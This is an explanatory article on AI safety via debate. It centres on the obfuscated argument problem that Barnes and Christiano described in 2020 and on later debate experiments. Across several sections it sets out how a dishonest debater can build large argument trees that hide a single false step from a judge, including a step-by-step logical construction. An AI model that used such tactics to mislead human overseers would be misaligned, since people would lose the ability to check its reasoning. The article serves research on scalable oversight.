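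Each random choice excludes about half of the remaining errors. Suppose Alice has overstated the total by 8, and it takes ten rounds to reach an interval small enough to count. After three rounds, the part that she and Bob are discussing contains only about one error. Bob then has to choose the right half seven more times, so his chance of finding an error is about 1 in 128. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 16, Bob could count the primes, so he always knew which half to choose.

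### Two arguments that look the same

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the problem more generally and called it the obfuscated argument problem. An argument is obfuscated in their sense if both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but:

- a small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a flaw by searching through it in any simple way;
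- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Later definitions are shorter. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an argument that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the simplest case, in which only one sub-claim is false and the opponent can only guess which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) emphasizes that the dishonest debater needs only a computationally efficient strategy, while the honest debater has to solve an intractable problem to win.

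If judges rejected any large argument that the opponent insisted had a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat a correct one by insisting the same. Barnes and Christiano couldn't see how a judge would tell the honest claim from the dishonest one.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks like it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
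| Effect of a few flawed steps | They make the argument invalid | They would make the argument invalid |
| Size | Too large to find a flaw by random search | Too large to find a flaw by random search |
| What the opponent says | "There's a flaw, but I can't tell where" | "There's a flaw, but I can't tell where" |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

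Only the last row could help a judge, and it doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 98% chance of finding no error, compared with 100% if every step were correct. Finding 20 correct steps is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

If the honest debater could convince the judge that the opponent should have found any flaw that existed, the opponent's criticism would not be very convincing without one. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge of this. The claim may be untrue, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. They may also know it only from an intuition built up over many similar problems, which they can't explain to the judge.

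### A number with unknown factors

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. In 2020, nobody had found those primes. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, and the dishonest debater says it doesn't.

The honest debater can be sure of this without knowing the factors. If an odd number n is prime, for example, then dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, though nothing in this calculation tells you that it equals 7 × 13. A computer can run a test of this kind on RSA-2048 almost instantly. The honest debater reports the result and gives a proof that the test works, which has two parts:

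1. A certain lemma (a smaller mathematical result) is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as not prime.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but can't say which. If the honest debater could always tell which claim to challenge, they could factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand rounds by repeatedly halving the range that might contain the smaller factor.

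A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, describes a version in which Alice divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Since there are only two factors, at most two of her claims are false. If there are a thousand intervals, Bob may have to check nearly all of her claims before he finds a false one.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint as the honest debater, saying that the proof about the primality test must contain a mistake, although they don't know in which step. However far the debate goes into either argument, it ends at a step that one debater says is correct and the other says is very probably, but not certainly, correct.

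The judge could resolve the dispute by checking enough steps. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if checking that many steps is feasible, an elaborate debate is unnecessary. Both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for mistakes in them.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would be a problem for debate, because the two arguments look so different. Barnes told Filan that the proof for a primality test isn't very long, and that a mistake in it would obviously be much easier to find than the factors. The honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge. If the proof contained a mistake, the opponent should have been able to point it out. The honest debater's failure to name a factor means very little, since factoring such a number is known to be extremely hard. Researchers could also tell judges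 not to trust arguments of this type.

The two researchers worried more about obfuscated arguments that don't stand out in this way. They noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

It is less clear how often a dishonest debater could find such an argument. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the error has to be spread thinly over many steps. This is easy with factors, which could be almost anywhere, but the commenter thought it might often be hard in other cases. Someone replied that weaker versions are common. If the task is to find the best example of something, Alice can offer the best one she has found so far, knowing that she could probably find a better one with more work. Bob can usually beat her by searching longer. With factoring, a bit more time doesn't help him, because he has nothing to show until he finds a factor.

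### One false leaf in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that can support any false claim if the dishonest debater can find enough statements that are as likely to be true as false. It relies on the meaning of "implies" in logic, where "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true, whatever F is.

Let F be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

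- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

If both claims were true, F would follow. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false: claim 1 if A is false, or claim 2 if A is true. The honest debater knows all this but can't tell which claim to challenge without knowing whether A is true.

The dishonest debater now has to support each of these claims in turn. To defend claim 1, they pick another statement, B, at even odds, and say:

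- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A

To defend claim 2, they do the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

These four claims are the leaves of the argument tree. Each pair of leaves implies the claim above it, so the honest debater can't object to the argument's structure and can only object that one of the leaves is false.

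Suppose first that A is true. Anything implies a true statement, so 1.1 and 1.2 are true. "A implies F" is false, because A is true and F is false. If C is true, 2.1 is false because it says that something true implies something false, and 2.2 is true because it starts from 2.1, which is false. If C is false, 2.1 is true, and 2.2 is false because it goes from a true claim to a false one.

If A is false, "A implies F" is true, so 2.1 and 2.2 are both true. The only mistake is now in 1.1 if B is true, or in 1.2 if B is false.

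| Case | Chance | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | 25% | False | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | 25% | True | False | True | True |
| A true, C true | 25% | True | True | False | True |
| A true, C false | 25% | True | True | True | False |

Exactly one leaf is false in every case, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. The chances are exactly equal only if someone who knows that A is false would still give B even odds of being true, and someone who knows that A is true would still give C even odds.

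The first split uses A on its own, but the second uses "B implies A" rather than B alone. If the dishonest debater had supported A with "B" and "B implies A", B could have been false even when A was true. The tree would then sometimes have contained two false leaves, which would be easier to find. "B implies A" can be false only if A is false, so the dishonest debater never adds a mistake to a correct part of the argument.

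They can keep splitting claims like this for as long as they want. A true claim always splits into two true ones, while a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. Each new layer doubles the number of leaves, but only one leaf is false. After ten layers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and an honest debater who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. A judge who checked 100 different leaves would still have about a 90% chance of missing it.

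The dishonest debater has little work to do. The full tree needs 1,023 statements at even odds, one for each split, but a debate that follows one path through it needs only ten, and the dishonest debater never has to find out whether any of those ten is true.

The scoring rules introduced in 2020 don't solve this either. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a debater gave up 1 point to choose each new topic and earned 10 for exposing a false claim. In a tree with ten layers, the honest debater would have to give up 10 points for a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning 10, so they would do better by leaving the false claim unchallenged.

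### From logic to physics

Nobody would argue this way in ordinary language, because a chain of statements like "B implies A" would look very strange to a judge. For real debates, Barnes and Christiano describe a looser version of the procedure. The debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true, and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. "B implies A" meets this requirement exactly, because it is certain to be true if A is true and has a 50% chance of being true if A is false.

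The sub-claim also has to be strong enough that the debater can use it to support their answer if it is false but the judge accepts it. It must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

After many repetitions, the debater may have reached a true claim, which is easy to defend. Otherwise, they have collected many false claims that they are allowed to assume, and with enough of these they can argue for almost anything.

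The argument about the pipes has a similar form. To argue that water from one pipe squirts further, the dishonest debater can claim that the pressure in that pipe is higher. A physicist might well say this, and it would support the answer if it were true. An honest debater who only knows that the conclusion is wrong can't easily tell whether the mistake is in the claim about pressure or in the step from higher pressure to a longer jet.

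By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought it was possible to make obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions the team had been studying. They published three examples as argument trees, about the icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with one answer from the honest debater and one from the dishonest debater. The dishonest debater supports their answer with the questions below it. If their answers to those questions were right, their answer to the question above should be the better one. In one tree, for instance, answering "yes" to each of two questions should show that the right answer to the main question is "It speeds up".

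Such a tree can be flawed in two ways. A dishonest answer may be obviously worse than the honest one, or the answers below a node may not support the answer above it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws in their three trees without going through every node. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

One reader noticed from the probabilities in the ball example that the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as you would if you knew only that the conclusion was false. Any understanding the debater had of the physics hadn't helped them find the mistake.

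### Honest arguments are long too

A judge could still reject obfuscated arguments if honest ones were noticeably shorter or simpler. To see whether they were, Barnes and Christiano also published parts of two honest argument trees. The first already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The second, about the three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf.

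In the larger tree, the biggest disagreement at any leaf was between an honest debater who was about 100% sure and a dishonest debater who said 96%. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. The dishonest debater can therefore reject the conclusion while saying that every step is very probably correct.

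At a single leaf, the judge has to decide whether a step is practically certain or just very likely. Barnes and Christiano estimated that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest debater, and thought this was probably unrealistic. The scoring rule from 2020 gives a similar figure. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest debater says 96%. If the judge's estimate is treated as the true probability, the honest debater scores better only when that estimate is above about 98.9%. A judge who doesn't know much physics and has only a few minutes to decide will rarely be that sure of a step.

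The iceberg tree also had a node where the honest debater would probably have lost, because whoever wrote the tree hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available as evidence. To repair it, the honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, which are gravity, the buoyancy of the ice in water and its slight buoyancy in air. Defending the correct answer to a short puzzle had come to require a long argument that was easy to get wrong.

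Barnes and Christiano also considered recognising an obfuscated argument by the fact that it isn't the reason the debater believes the answer, but this is often true of honest arguments too. Someone who is good at physics may reach an answer through shortcuts and instinct. In a debate, they have to justify the shortcuts to a judge who doesn't share their experience, or give a longer argument that avoids them. The argument the judge sees may then have little to do with how the debater worked out the answer.

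A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated, and was told that this was the obvious next step. But the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel, just from having solved many similar problems, that one approach will get messy and that another is cleaner. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument suspicious because it used forces where an argument about energy would usually be simpler, but that in a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Most judges have the same problem with any subject they haven't studied.

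Obfuscated arguments don't depend on the structured rules. Barnes and Christiano also give examples from free-text debates. It was less clear how much these arguments helped the dishonest side in those debates, because dishonest debaters had so many other tactics.

### What the human debates added

Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had, several years earlier, raised the general problem that a debater might be unable to find the best move. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no practical system could achieve optimal play. They hoped that debaters who came close to it would still try to be honest, and would sometimes miss an argument without meaning to mislead anyone, but they admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

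Irving and colleagues also described a debate that comes close to an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice and Bob debate the result of a long simulation in which each step involves some chance. Alice can choose the chance events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. This is like reporting a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads. No single toss looks suspicious, so Bob can't win by challenging one. The debate would have a definite answer if the rules fixed all the chance events in advance. But Irving and colleagues thought real AI systems probably couldn't learn to play that version, especially if small changes early in the simulation had large effects later.

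The researchers also wanted judges to reward debaters for admitting that they didn't know something, but only if they could show that their ignorance was justified. Debate would be useless if debaters could successfully plead ignorance about every question. Obfuscated arguments make this balance harder to strike, because an honest debater may only be able to say "I know there's a flaw but I can't find it", and a dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument.

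Barnes and Christiano observed that, in debates between people in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often create an obfuscated argument deliberately and make it look like honest play. Before the human debates, such arguments might have seemed to arise only with unusual problems, such as factoring huge numbers, but Barnes told Filan that they don't have to involve any known hard problem. For example, the dishonest debater can make a series of confusing claims about physics and keep supporting them with more claims. There must be a mistake somewhere, but the honest debater can't tell where. Barnes and Christiano thought this might point to fairly general dishonest strategies, although Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that they work.

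## Why did the results weaken confidence in debate?

A debate examines only a small part of an argument, so the judge has to assume that the losing side would have attacked any serious flaw elsewhere. This assumption fails when the argument is obfuscated. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify much less than they had hoped.

### What one path can prove

As Barnes described the original hope to Filan, one debater has a whole argument tree in mind, and the other searches it for a leaf with a mistake. If the search ends at a leaf with no mistake, the judge can be confident that the rest of the tree is sound too.

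The judge's confidence should depend on how good the opponent is at finding false leaves. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that it is sound and a 50% chance that exactly one leaf is false. The opponent follows a path to a leaf that turns out to be true. If the opponent would always have found a false leaf, the judge can be certain that the argument is sound. If the opponent would have found it nine times out of ten, the judge should be about 91% sure. But an opponent who was guessing would have missed the false leaf 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the judge should be only 50.02% sure.

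Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that people could trust an argument only if checking branches at random would expose its flaws. Small arguments meet this condition. If an argument has 20 steps and one is false, a hundred random checks will miss the error less than 1% of the time.

A large argument can also meet the condition if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. An election count is robust if the winner has a big lead, since a few miscounted votes won't change the result. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of 1,000 steps are false, 50 random checks will find a false step in more than 99% of cases where it is wrong. A judge who finds none can be fairly sure of the conclusion.

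Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still verify arguments too large for a person to understand alone, as long as these were small compared with the amount of computation used in training. The original hope was that debate could verify much larger arguments, since fifty rounds would have been enough for one with more than a quadrillion leaves.

### From NEXP to MA

Barnes and Christiano had never expected real systems to have the unlimited computing power that the theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume. They hoped instead AI systems would learn clever ways of representing a problem that let them solve it without working through an enormous argument in human terms. In a debate, the systems would translate only the disputed parts for the judge.

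They now called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify. If the debaters are fast programs, debate can only solve problems in the complexity class MA.

MA is short for "Merlin–Arthur". Merlin, the prover, may need unlimited computing power to find a proof, but the proof has to be short enough for Arthur, the verifier, to check.

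Barnes explained to Filan that if the honest debater doesn't know which branch contains the flaw, they can only choose one at random, which a coin toss could do just as well. One system could present the argument while coin tosses decide which part to examine. The second debater then adds nothing, so the setup is equivalent to one prover and a checker with access to randomness.

This rules out debates like the prime-counting example. Debaters with unlimited computing power could settle how many primes there are below a 300-digit number in about a thousand rounds. Realistic debaters couldn't reliably find a false count, and Alice has no obvious way to give a short proof of her total. They could still show that a particular 300-digit number isn't prime, because a fast checker can repeat the test.

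The step down to MA is less well established than the earlier theorems. Barnes said the reasoning is fairly simple if every step of an argument has to be true. It is less clear what could replace the second debater if some parts offer alternatives and only one has to be right. She told Filan that the proofs had been "a bit of a headache" and that the team still wasn't sure it had got everything right.

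Barnes and Christiano believed this limit had caused serious problems in the human debates, though they admitted that a complaint about complexity classes might seem academic.

### What experts know but can't show

The team wanted a method that would let people learn anything an AI system knows. If a system recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, its supervisors should be able to find out what those consequences are. Barnes and Christiano were concerned with harm that a system causes knowingly. A supervisor who knew everything the system knew could also foresee that harm, and could train the system not to make plans that would cause it.

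As a working hypothesis, the researchers divided the knowledge of people and AI systems into two broad kinds. One comes from step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation, and debate is designed to check that reasoning. The other comes from learning a pattern from many examples.

Patterns learned from experience are harder to check. For example, a physicist who has used energy-based methods on 1,000 problems of a certain type and got 900 right can reasonably be 90% sure of the answer those methods give to another problem of that type. But this confidence comes from the track record, and the physicist may not be able to explain why the methods work so well.

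In principle, a debater could defend the track record like a count of primes, by claiming 450 successes in the first 500 problems and 450 in the second 500 and inviting the opponent to challenge either figure. Barnes told Filan that this is impractical because an efficient learner doesn't keep such records. Training leaves an AI system with a useful habit but no exact record of how well it worked on each part of the training data, so neither debater would know which figure to challenge.

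A physicist might need a very long argument to justify an answer to a layperson without relying on experience, because the layperson lacks the physicist's concepts. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

The researchers still thought it plausible that long arguments made of steps people can understand could support much of what an AI system knows. But debate could fail even when such an argument exists. The system's own concepts may be so different from the argument's structure that it couldn't find an error in the argument. Even if it could, it might have no way to convince the judge that the error exists.

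Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. In their view, researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, as later debate rules try to do, or find a way to trust what a system has learned from data without verifying it through debate each time. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would be better for investigating this than more debates between people.

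### The same trouble in iterated amplification

Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate. They expected to use something closer to iterated amplification. They studied debate because it was easier to test with people and had basically the same limitations. She said Irving was perhaps more inclined to think that developers would use something like debate.

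A problem with debate was therefore also a problem for amplification. According to a reply to a reader in the comments on the December update, amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. The resulting answer may be wrong, and people can't always tell a bad split from a good one without going through the whole tree of sub-questions.

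For example, suppose someone divides the possible factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody had factored at the time, into a thousand intervals and asks a model whether each interval contains a factor. "Almost certainly not" is a reasonable answer every time. If the person treats each answer as a "no", they will wrongly conclude that the number has no factors. Someone who understood factoring would see the mistake, but they might miss the same kind of mistake in an unfamiliar part of physics.

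Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, agreed that the problem affects amplification but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. Shah thought researchers might be able to deal with it using existing methods for making AI systems more robust, but was confused about how this would work and wanted more research.

### Could better rules get around the limit?

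Readers of the update suggested several ways around the problem. One proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge could understand. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text. If the honest debater said a passage was unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to point to the sentences that supported it.

The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write out, so it doesn't take debate beyond MA. At one step per second, a debater could write out a thousand steps in about 17 minutes, but a tree with fifty layers would take about 36 million years.

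The other suggestion is to hold a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This works only when there are explicit reasons for suspicion, as with RSA-2048. A physicist may sense from experience that arguments of a certain sort usually go wrong, but that sense is hard to check through debate, and a dishonest debater can claim the same about an honest argument.

Judges also couldn't rely on length and complexity as warning signs, because honest arguments can be long and complex too. A judge who distrusted every long argument would have to reject the correct answer to the iceberg puzzle along with the wrong one. The judge would then learn nothing from the debate, even though this is the kind of question where judges most need help.

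### The case for carrying on

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was less discouraged by the result. In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (January 2021), he argued that debate was probably the most exciting direction in safety research and responded to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Ngo first replied that the physics puzzles were unusually confusing, sometimes even to people with PhDs in physics. Someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't judge a different approach. The debates therefore provide little evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Ngo suggested that top physicists might need only a few weeks of practice on such puzzles to refute the misleading arguments, but nobody had yet tested this.

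He also pointed out that the debaters couldn't make predictions and test them. He wrote that people had argued for thousands of years without learning much outside mathematics, and that progress came quickly once they began to rely on experiments. An experiment would help with the two pipes, since anyone could turn on the water and measure how far it goes. The team had avoided questions that debaters could answer only by having seen the result, because it wanted to test explanations. Ngo argued that harmful actions have consequences people can verify, so evidence should help with the cases that matter most for safety. His argument is more convincing for consequences that people can test on a small scale than for ones that appear only after a plan has been carried out.

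Ngo's other objection was that the team expected too much. Even cooperative people can't put everything they know into words, so it seemed unrealistic to demand this of an AI system. Reliable access to even part of what a system knows would be useful, and detecting a coming catastrophe should be much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. Barnes partly agreed when she spoke to Filan three months later. She thought knowing everything a model knows would be enough for safety, but was less sure it was necessary. Still, she called it "kind of a scary position" to face a model that knows things it isn't telling you.

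Part of Ngo's case assumes that AI debaters would understand the rest of the argument tree well enough for one path to represent it. Like Irving and colleagues in 2018, he compared debate to a game of Go. Obfuscated arguments call this assumption into question. Honest debaters would sometimes lose through small mistakes, and developers could run the same debate many times to reduce the effect of bad luck, but this doesn't help if the honest debater is guessing where the flaw is. If each debate had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw, ten debates would still miss it about 99% of the time.

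In the comments on Ngo's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, raised a different concern. He argued that people evolved to resist persuasion by other people, but that a system searching much harder for convincing statements should eventually find ones that defeat human judgment in ways nobody understands. Ngo agreed that debate would fail at some point. He hoped it would first let people evaluate more complex arguments than they can now, and so help them find a safety method that keeps working with more capable systems, but he said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

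### Imitative generalisation

Meanwhile, Barnes and Christiano were working on a way to make knowledge from experience easier to check. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) explains the idea with photographs of dogs. Suppose the huskies in all the labelled photographs are standing on snow. A neural network trained on them might learn that a lot of white pixels means "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. With imitative generalisation, developers instead search for written instructions that people find plausible and that help them label the photographs correctly. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow" fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the first much more plausible. People then use the chosen instructions to label new photographs, and a model learns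 to imitate them.

In mathematical terms, the developers look for the instructions z that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone following them would give photograph x its correct label y. The sum covers all the labelled photographs.

For debate, the instructions would be a written record of what a system had learned from its data. Debaters who disagreed about whether to use forces or energy could consult this record instead of arguing about thousands of past problems. Barnes told Filan that a debate could then end either in a step of reasoning or in something in the record. The record might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate or amplification to use it.

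The idea faced serious obstacles. Searching through long texts for the best one is hard, and some knowledge may be almost impossible to put into words. Barnes gives the example of instructions for how proteins fold. The search might also settle on an instruction to copy a certain neural network's answers. That instruction could fit the data perfectly without teaching people anything about how the network reaches those answers. One possible remedy was to replace the text with an annotated neural network, with notes identifying, for example, the part that detects dogs' ears. Barnes described the idea as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review, also stresses that many details remained to be worked out.

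By April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate. She told Filan that she was doing safety strategy work at OpenAI and a few small experiments related to imitative generalisation, while Christiano was starting his own research organisation. She saw rewriting the rules as a way to find out which problems were deep. The team had moved on because it was sufficiently convinced that obfuscated arguments were a real limitation. But she also said that the case for this was "really not very solid" and hoped that someone else would test it.

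## How strong is the evidence, then and since?

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts in their February 2020 write-up, but the team never published how often the honest side won. Neither that write-up nor the December update gives the number of debates or a dataset. Barnes and Christiano did link to five argument trees and a few debate transcripts, which show what the arguments looked like but not how often they fooled anyone.

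One reader of the December update asked the team to release the questions, arguments and counter-claims, but no reply appears in the thread. Other readers didn't have permission to open some of the linked documents. The posts explain the team's reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check it, but outsiders can't check the debates themselves.

### What a small record can support

A few debates can be good evidence that a set of rules doesn't work. If judges got 90% of debates right under some format, the chance that they would get three or more of the first five wrong would be less than 1%. Showing that a format works takes many more debates. Judges would have to get 29 in a row right before anyone could be 95% confident that their true success rate was above 90%. Even these figures assume that the debates are unrelated, but OpenAI's team kept reusing a few favourite puzzles with a small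 pool of players.

The human debates are stronger evidence of what went wrong than of what the new rules fixed. The published exchanges show clearly how a debater can dodge a question or switch between two meanings of "the iceberg". But the team didn't report debates on the same questions with and without a given rule, so it is harder to confirm that recursion and cross-examination solved these problems.

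The evidence for obfuscated arguments is mixed. The formal logic example proves that such arguments are possible in principle, and the three physics trees suggest that people can make similar ones in ordinary language. But how hard a flaw is to find depends on who is looking for it, and the answer was "Not systematically" when a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts.

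Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown the problem by experiment. She said they "came up with a bunch of these arguments, eyeballed them" and concluded that people could get good at making them with practice. She didn't think this should necessarily convince anyone else, though she herself was pessimistic.

The debates also involved few people and mostly one subject. The acknowledgements for the two years name eleven people besides the researchers who took part in debates or experiments, though the lists may be incomplete. Nearly all the published examples are physics puzzles, and one reader wondered whether the problem was unique to physics.

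It is also hard to know how well results from human liars apply to AI ones. According to the reply about other experts, AI systems might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it. Failure by the team's liars would therefore have been only limited reassurance. But an AI system might also find flaws that the human honest debaters missed. Training would improve both sides, and experiments with people can't show which would improve more.

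In other respects, the work was more demanding than most of the experiments that followed. The debaters knew the questions in depth and had practised, and the researchers kept looking for new ways to win dishonestly. Because the researchers wanted judges to be right nearly every time, they treated a dishonest win as a problem to explain rather than noise. This approach is well suited to finding obfuscated arguments, which require a liar who has worked hard on one question and an honest opponent who knows enough to be sure the conclusion is wrong.

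### Second thoughts in 2025

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed new rules for dealing with obfuscated arguments. Barnes praised the theory in the comments but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether the problem was serious. She also pointed out two possible weaknesses in her earlier work.

Barnes found it "definitely plausible" that the general recipe for building obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge. She also thought it plausible that honest debaters "weren't using the right tactics" and could have made more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

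An argument is much less likely to fail if it rests on independent evidence. Suppose three claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all three to be right, it has a 27% chance of failing. If each claim supports the conclusion separately, the chance that two or more are wrong is less than 3%. In the ice puzzle, an honest debater could calculate how much water the ice displaces and also use Epstein's argument about sliding the bubble to the top of the iceberg. A slip in the arithmetic wouldn't affect the second argument, but the two aren't fully independent because both rely on the same principle of flotation.

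If the honest debaters neglected arguments like these, they may have lost debates they could have won. But Barnes didn't think better tactics would always help, because debaters may know things for which they have no compact and stable argument. Her example, which she credited to Christiano, was unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated text. She thought such cases were easy to find but might be relatively rare.

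### What should an experiment measure?

Irving agreed with Barnes and said he hoped to see more debate experiments with people. He thought later experiments on supervising capable AI systems, with or without debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". As a result, he wrote, too little experimental work had examined the details.

An underpowered experiment is likely to miss a real effect, often because its sample is too small. Suppose dishonest debaters use an obfuscated argument in one debate in ten, and it wins them half of those debates, which they would otherwise have lost. Judges' accuracy might then fall from 85% to 80%. An experiment would need about 900 judgments in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting this difference, and researchers still couldn't identify the cause from the overall figures.

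Barnes argued for a different kind of experiment, in which better-informed, well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to ask whether debate produced the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether it beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many judgments, so each one has to be quick and shallow. Collecting 1,800 judgments would take 1,800 hours if judges spent an hour on each debate, as some did in 2019. Irving said this high standard set her experiments apart from some later ones.

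Barnes's approach relies on a few carefully studied questions, which may not be typical, so Irving also wanted more datasets designed to look for obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested asking whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

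### Experiments with a hidden text

Several later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Typically, only the debaters can read the text, so the judge relies on what they quote. OpenAI's team had tried a similar task in 2019 but published no results.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* before reporting their own. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first of them in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A dishonest debater can mislead a judge in two turns but has little room to build an argument too large to search, so these results are weak evidence about obfuscated arguments.

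Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled debaters. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about a story the judge hadn't read, and they could support their claims with certified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges did significantly better with debate, and their confidence more accurately reflected whether they were right.

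These debaters were good at arguing and had a reason to deceive the judge when they had the wrong answer. But a false claim about a story will often conflict with a passage that the honest debater can quote, so a flaw is harder to hide than in a physics argument, where each step may depend on a concept that the judge doesn't understand. The speaker also cautioned that the experiment covered only one domain.

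In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, both human and AI, and helped them more when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Part of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding the relevant passage, rather than helping the judge check an argument. The models in Khan's experiment did have an incentive to persuade, but their disputes were still about a text they could quote.

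### When the judge has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and others, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks that combine text and images. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues add that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one. Mathematics and code leave more room for long, flawed arguments than reading questions do. But Kenton and colleagues hadn't trained their models to win debates, so the models had no chance to learn through practice that obfuscation could help.

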